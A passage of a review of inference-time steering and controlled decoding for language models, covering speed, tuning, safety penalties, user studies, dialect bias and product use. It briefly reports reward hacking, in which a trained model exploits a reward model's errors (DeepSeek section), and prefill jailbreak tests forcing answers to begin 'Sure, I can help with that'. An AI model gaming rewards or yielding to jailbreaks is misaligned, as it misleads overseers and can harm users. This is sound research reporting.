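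A full group of eight needs one guidance calculation instead of eight, and one full pass of the diffusion model plus seven partial passes instead of eight full passes. Thaker and colleagues timed 128-token answers on an A5000 graphics card, using a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each method generated four answers per prompt and kept the best. The table shows the time per answer and the reward of the best answer.

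| Base model and prompts | Unguided | Guidance at every token | FastGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JudgeBench | 10.8 s, 1.52 | 37.3 s, 2.53 | 9.6 s, 2.08 |
| Dream-7B, RM-Bench | 6.3 s, 4.41 | 22.9 s, 5.42 | 6.2 s, 4.70 |
| Dream-7B, Reward-Bench-2 | 5.5 s, 2.60 | 20.4 s, 3.39 | 7.3 s, 3.25 |
| LLaDA-8B, JudgeBench | 11.8 s, 2.65 | 45.3 s, 3.23 | 10.3 s, 2.76 |
| LLaDA-8B, RM-Bench | 6.6 s, 4.39 | 24.9 s, 5.25 | 6.5 s, 4.53 |
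| LLaDA-8B, Reward-Bench-2 | 6.1 s, 2.19 | 26.9 s, 2.88 | 7.3 s, 2.58 |

FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as guidance at every token, but it kept only 16% to 82% of the reward that guidance added. A separate judge model rated FastGuide's answers almost the same as unguided ones, from 0.02 points worse to 0.05 points better on a scale from 1 to 5.

FastGuide can run as fast as unguided generation partly because it skips most of the diffusion model's full passes. The same shortcut could also speed up unguided generation, which would make guidance look slower by comparison.

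### Settings that change each other's effects

Running times don't include the time spent finding good settings. For token-by-token steering, these settings include the steering strength, the number of candidate tokens and the temperature. The program divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly.

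Changing the temperature can unintentionally change the steering strength. At a strength of 4, a forecast that is 0.1 higher multiplies a token's odds by 1.5. If the program adds the forecast to the logits and then applies a temperature of 0.5, the factor becomes 2.2. If it applies the temperature to the base model's logits first, the factor stays at 1.5, but the steering has to overcome larger gaps between those logits.

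The scorer's scale matters as much as the strength. RAD's scores run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 between two candidates multiplies the odds by 20 only at a strength of 30. Average rewards in SIA's tests ranged from about −23 to 18. On that scale, two candidates can easily differ by 3, which multiplies the odds by 20 at a strength of 1.

The right strength also depends on the other settings. With RAD, strong steering harmed fluency much more when there were more candidate tokens. With SIA, raising the strength lowered the quality of Qwen3's answers to general instructions when SIA steered every token, but higher strengths worked well when it steered fewer tokens. In blockwise selection, shorter blocks need a smaller K to keep the text equally close to the base model.

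The computation needed to test every combination of settings grows quickly. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination on 100 prompts, with 4,000 generated tokens per prompt, would require generating about 410 million tokens.

### How far a good setting carries over

A setting can have a wide safe range that ends abruptly. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested GGRO's entropy threshold on 100 harmful requests, with each answer made to begin "Sure, I can help with that." The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer and how many of its tokens GGRO inserted.

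| Entropy threshold | Harmful answers | Inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 16.2% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 13.8% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 9.7% |
| 1.75 | 30% | 8.5% |
| 2.0 | 38% | 6.3% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 3.1% |

Thresholds between 0.5 and 1.5 differ mainly in how much computation they require. At 2.0, the value the paper used for reasoning questions, the rate of harmful answers rises by 12 percentage points. Someone who tuned GGRO on reasoning and then used it for safety would therefore lose much of its protection. The paper also used a threshold of 1.0 for a Qwen model on the same kind of request, and fewer rewriting attempts for a smaller Llama model on two tasks.

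Some settings carry over between models. Thaker and colleagues used the same group size, confidence threshold and window for both diffusion models and all three sets of prompts. SIA's best entropy threshold stayed close to 1.0 across models and goals. The share of tokens above that threshold was larger for harmful requests, so steering a fixed share of tokens would have worked less well than using a fixed threshold.

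Base models need different amounts of steering because their unsteered outputs differ. A harm limit that one model meets without steering may be unattainable for another. A new tokenizer can also make the scorer less reliable, as happened when Deng and Raffel moved RAD to LLaMA, and adjusting the steering strength cannot fully fix that.

### When one method gets more tuning than another

A new method can look better than its rivals because its developers tried more settings. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, each with a true failure rate of 30%, and a developer tests each on 100 prompts. If the measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 22%. An equally good rival tested at one setting would average 30%. Using the same prompts for every setting makes the measurement errors more alike and reduces this advantage, but testing the chosen setting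 on fresh prompts removes the advantage entirely.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reduces this problem by tuning its competitors' settings too, but two choices still favour GGRO. CARDS, the competitor closest to it in running time, used the entropy threshold chosen for GGRO. Best-of-K always generated 64 answers, although its accuracy in the paper's MMLU-Pro test peaked at a smaller number and then fell. A smaller K would have been faster and might have been more accurate.

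In SIA's main comparison, the methods had similar computing budgets but different sampling settings. Token-level methods drew from the 10 most likely tokens, while best-of-K and blockwise beam search drew from the top 40. The wider range gives a search more variety but also more poor tokens, especially with a base model without instruction training. The experiment doesn't show which effect was larger.

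Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. ARGS lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average reward on general instructions from 1.8 to −9.6 in SIA's tests, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school science questions from 84% to 92% in GGRO's tests. The models, tasks and reward models all differed, so tuning may explain only part of the difference in results.

### Calculating a safety penalty

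Someone who wants helpful answers with little harm usually has to guess how heavily to penalize harm. Chittepu and colleagues replace the guess with a calculation. Their method, LARA, starts with a limit on average harm and scores each answer by

helpfulness − μ × harm

where μ is the penalty. LARA looks for the smallest μ that keeps average harm within the limit.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers. One has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, and the other has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of −1. At a steering strength of 1 and with no penalty on harm, the harmful answer appears 73% of the time and average harm is 0.46. If the limit on average harm is zero, the two answers must be equally likely, so 2 − μ = 1 + μ and the penalty μ is 0.5.

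The program samples answers to many prompts once, then reweights them to calculate the average harm for any penalty μ. Raising μ never raises the calculated average, so the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each, which meant generating and scoring 40,000 answers, but the search itself needs no further text.

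They then tested the penalty with best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B. Lower harm scores are better.

| Harm limit | Calculated penalty | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | |

LARA met every achievable limit in this test. In the table, tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the penalty by ten, which makes the right penalty hard to guess. The match isn't exact, partly because the calculation assumes that answers appear in proportion to their exponentiated scores, while best-of-20 always picks the highest-scoring answer.

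Someone still has to choose the limit, and its units have no meaning outside the harm model. Chittepu and colleagues set it at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started with different levels of harm. They also warn that the penalty may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in use. They suggest recalculating the penalty on many resampled versions of the calibration set and using one of the higher results, but they don't analyse how well this works.

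LARA is only a heuristic for token-by-token steering because its calculation applies to whole answers. Steering with ARGS, CD-Q or a version of ARGS trained on partial texts made the model less helpful than it was unsteered, according to separate models that scored helpfulness and harm. Best-of-K with LARA did better, but a model trained with an explicit safety limit had the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

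GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated best-of-K about the same with no penalty, the calculated penalty and a much higher one. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the separate models), so it may not have distinguished the two. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

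### Reshaping the reward for each prompt

Another approach keeps the steering strength fixed and changes the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. The developer moves first by choosing the reward, knowing that the steered model will trade it off against staying close to the base model.

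In one example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Steering by those values at a strength of 1 raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. If the developer instead supplies rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the neutral answer's share rises to 69%.

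With only two answers, this is the same as tripling the steering strength, but with more answers the two differ. If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum B, Wang and colleagues prove that the best choice for the user is to give B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. In effect, this turns a numerical reward into a pass-or-fail one, with a separate threshold for each prompt.

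The correct pass mark equals the average value of the answers after steering, which is 1.69 in the example with B = 3. For a real prompt, the program samples several answers from the base model and searches for the pass mark that satisfies this condition. Sampling eight complete answers for a new prompt would take as much generation as best-of-8, although Wang and colleagues describe the extra work as minimal.

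The method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each baseline, with GPT-4 as the judge. Because ties count in its favour, a method only as good as the baseline would score above 50%. Someone still has to choose B, which limits how far the steered model can move from the base model. A high B brings back the risk of over-optimization that the limit is meant to prevent.

The learned guidance schedules of Zhou and Van de Cruys also remove the need to set a strength by hand, but someone still has to train a schedule for each task and decide how to weigh success against perplexity.

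## What readers, users and developers report

Most researchers who test steering judge the text with classifiers, other language models or perplexity, and few ask its intended readers. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) did ask them in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, which tested whether FUDGE could keep a chatbot's Japanese simple enough for beginners.

### A conversation partner for beginners

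The chatbot was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Jin and colleagues compared four ways of keeping its replies easy:

- A simple prompt named the student's level, such as "absolute beginner".
- A detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions that the student knew.
- Overgeneration wrote five replies and chose one by its estimated share of difficult words.
- FUDGE used a classifier that predicts from a prefix how difficult the whole sentence will be.

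Their version of FUDGE gives each of the 50 most likely tokens the score

0.8 × (classifier's output) + 0.2 × (base model's logit)

Bayes' rule would give the base model and the classifier equal weight. Multiplying the base model's logits by 0.2 also flattens its probability distribution, so that odds of 39 to 1 between two words shrink to about 2 to 1 before the program adds the classifier's part. The text still stayed fluent, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the limit of 50 candidates. Fluency fell sharply when they raised the classifier's weight above 0.9.

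Six students from Japanese courses at the University of Pennsylvania took part, five of them at the two lowest levels of the standard proficiency test. Each student talked with all four versions for six turns, without knowing which was which. After every reply, the student read a transcript, marked the words they hadn't understood and said whether they had followed the overall meaning. They rated each conversation from 1 to 10 after it ended.

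| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Natural | Comfortable | Effortful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Overgeneration | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the rise from 39.4% to 83.3%, but that compares FUDGE with the weaker prompt. Against the detailed prompt the gain is 25 percentage points, or nine replies out of 36. (No whole number of replies out of 36 gives 39.4%, but 13 out of 33 does, so a few ratings of the simple prompt may be missing.)

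FUDGE's replies seemed about as natural as those from overgeneration, because with six students the difference between 7.5 and 7.3 amounts to one student giving one more point. Students felt most comfortable with the detailed prompt, even though they understood fewer of its replies than FUDGE's.

Under both prompts, the language became harder as the conversation went on. In one conversation the chatbot drifted back towards its ordinary style, especially once the student asked for recommendations. Jin and colleagues suspect that patterns learned in training, such as listing recommended items, speed up this drift. FUDGE's replies didn't get noticeably harder over the six turns, perhaps because the classifier acts on every token, while an instruction appears only once, at the start.

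### What the automatic measures missed

In these same conversations, the detailed prompt instead scored best on two automatic measures, a readability formula and a classifier of proficiency levels.

FUDGE's advantage looked small in simulated conversations. When a second language model played the student, 15.7% of the chatbot's words were above the target level with the simple prompt, 13.3% with FUDGE, and 13.1% with GPT-4 Turbo and overgeneration. A stronger model might therefore have done as well as FUDGE with real students, who tried only Qwen.

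Jin and colleagues propose the share of words above a learner's level as a cheap substitute for human ratings, because it correlated strongly (0.78) with students' reports that they hadn't understood a reply. But in the human study, they calculated this share from words the students themselves had marked. The correlation therefore shows that students who marked many words also tended to report not understanding the reply, but not that a program with a vocabulary list could predict this.

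The study can't show how well the method works in other languages, or whether the students learned more Japanese, since each took part in a single 45-minute session. FUDGE's replies were shorter in the simulations (76 tokens on average, against 104 with the simple prompt and 128 with the detailed one), so some of the improvement may come from length alone. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier study of 160 English learners in which choosing among replies by difficulty made little difference, though hardly any of them were beginners.

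### Dialects

An average score can also hide harm to one group of users. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless text, and generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic.

They used pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in the English more typical of white Americans. They calculated each altered model's own perplexity on the tweets. A high perplexity means the altered model would be very unlikely to write the tweet.

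Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on those in white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Crowdworkers found a similar pattern when they compared steered completions of 100 half-finished tweets with completions by unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the completions were consistently lower in quality when the opening was in African American English. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often on these openings as on the others.

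Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, so the model avoids them more as the steering gets stronger. Further training on harmless text caused the same kind of damage, so replacing controlled decoding with training would not by itself solve the problem.

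Those results come from GPT-2, but a later study found a related bias in the reward models used to train and steer newer systems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and on machine-translated versions in African American English. Every model picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt and answers were in the dialect.

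All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream answers than to their translations into African American English, even when the prompt was in that dialect. Clumsy translation may explain some of this gap. On pairs that included tweets and speech by speakers of the dialect, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no clear difference.

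Mire and colleagues didn't steer any text, so the size of the effect on a finished answer is unknown. It is also unclear what users would want. The researchers cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### When an instruction is enough

FUDGE and PPLM were designed for models that could only continue a text. A model trained to follow instructions can be prompted to write something positive, and for many targets this works better. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared the two approaches on Mistral 7B Instruct. They also tested NeuroLogic, which forecasts by letting the model complete the text after each candidate token. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 10 for how well it met the target. The last column shows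 the ratings for texts that Ashok wrote himself.

| Target | Instruction | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensational | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

The instruction, a single untuned sentence, also got the highest fluency rating of the three methods on every target. Most of the gaps are only about half a point, with 50 prompts per target and 20 for world news, but nearly all are in the same direction. The experiment only compares the instruction with steering, so it doesn't show whether steering would improve a model that already has the instruction.

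Exact counts were much harder. The model wrote exactly five words 12% of the time when told to, and NeuroLogic did so 3% of the time. For exactly ten words, the rates were 14% and 9%. Neither method produced a text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic did better than the instruction when the target was exactly two sentences (100% against 92%) or three (96% against 88%). It may have failed at word counts because every simulated ending ran too long, which would give every candidate token the same score and leave steering with no effect. Ashok and Póczos did not test FUDGE on counts, although its ten-syllable lines of verse suggest that a trained forecast can help meet such targets.

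Specialized methods did better in a newer comparison. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems on the same prompts and averaged the results from three classifiers. For sentiment control, Llama 2 70B with a plain instruction succeeded 90.7% of the time, about the same as GeDi at 91.2%. For topic control, it succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% for GeDi and 72.1% for PPLM. When the text had to include several keywords, Llama used all of them 27.6% of the time, while a model trained for that task always did.

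The topic result conflicts with the ratings that Ashok and Póczos collected, in which the instruction did best on world news. All three topic classifiers in the newer study were trained on the same collection of news articles, so they may have missed passages that a reader would accept as on topic. The two studies also used different base models, and Lorandi and Belz had no human ratings that could resolve the conflict.

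Their study also shows that a published success rate can be a poor predictor of performance outside its original test. DExperts had a published rate of 95.4% on sentiment but scored 50.5% on the same set of prompts. Across the eight results they could compare, the correlation between old and new scores was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Instructions also seem to work less well when the target is a matter of degree or goes against a chatbot's habits. In *ECO Decoding* (2025), Llama 2 instructed to express a given emotion in dialogue did so less reliably than a far smaller model steered with FUDGE. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports that sliders that adjust token probabilities gave stronger and better calibrated control than prompts asking for a level on a numerical scale.

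Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, found that models have difficulty dropping their helpful manner when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) requires it. Their method works like classifier-free guidance, but contrasts the developer's prompt with a default prompt instead of no prompt. It raised the rate at which models refused off-topic requests by up to 45 percentage points. Neither this method nor the sliders forecast the finished text, so their results support intervening during decoding, but not prefix scorers in particular.

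All the direct comparisons between FUDGE and instructions used models released by 2024. Newer models may follow difficult instructions better, which would leave fewer targets that need steering.

### DeepSeek's account

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then abandoned them. Its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes three problems. The researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. They also struggled to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and human labelling was too slow to scale up. Finally, the model they were training would learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took extra resources.

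They also gave up on Monte Carlo tree search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, one reason was that the value model guiding the search was hard to train, so the language model couldn't keep improving through search.

Both attempts were meant to improve the model through training, so they don't show that a scorer would fail to guide a finished model. DeepSeek's researchers warn against concluding that the methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

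DeepSeek's results suggest that a scorer can add little to majority voting on some tests. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1 got 79.8% right with single attempts and 86.7% with a majority vote. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among them would solve just one more problem than the vote. A guided search might still find solutions that independent attempts miss.

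For safety, DeepSeek describes a separate risk control system around the model. In its test with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training), this system cut unsafe responses from 85.9% to 4.3%, largely by raising rejections from 1.9% to 87.3%. Unlike steering, such a filter can block a bad answer but doesn't turn it into a good one.

### Use in live products

The clearest public reports of similar methods in live products come from recommendation and advertising systems. In these systems, a model generates a sequence of codes that identifies a video or an advertisement, much as a language model generates tokens.

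The video company Kuaishou tested reward-guided decoding on its live-streaming service. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives its decoding rule from the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as controlled decoding, and uses a reward model to adjust the code probabilities. In a two-week test against the existing system, the click rate rose by 0.392% and viewing time by 0.689%.

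Tencent went further and used values for partial code sequences, so its system closely resembles a prefix scorer. *UniVA* (2026) describes a test on 20% of the traffic of an advertising platform within WeChat, from 7 to 11 March 2026. The version with these values earned more than the previous version. But Tencent also changed the training method, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of decoding.

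These results show that value-guided decoding can run fast enough for a large service. They are weaker evidence about prose, because a sequence of item codes has no grammar or style to damage, and the company can measure clicks directly.

Public reports of prefix scorers in chatbots or writing assistants are hard to find. Companies rarely disclose how they decode, so some may use these scorers without saying so. If few do, the reason could be running costs, the work of maintaining a scorer for each new model, or that instructions and training already meet most needs. None of these reasons would mean that the method fails, but without documented use there is no evidence of how it performs over months with real users.
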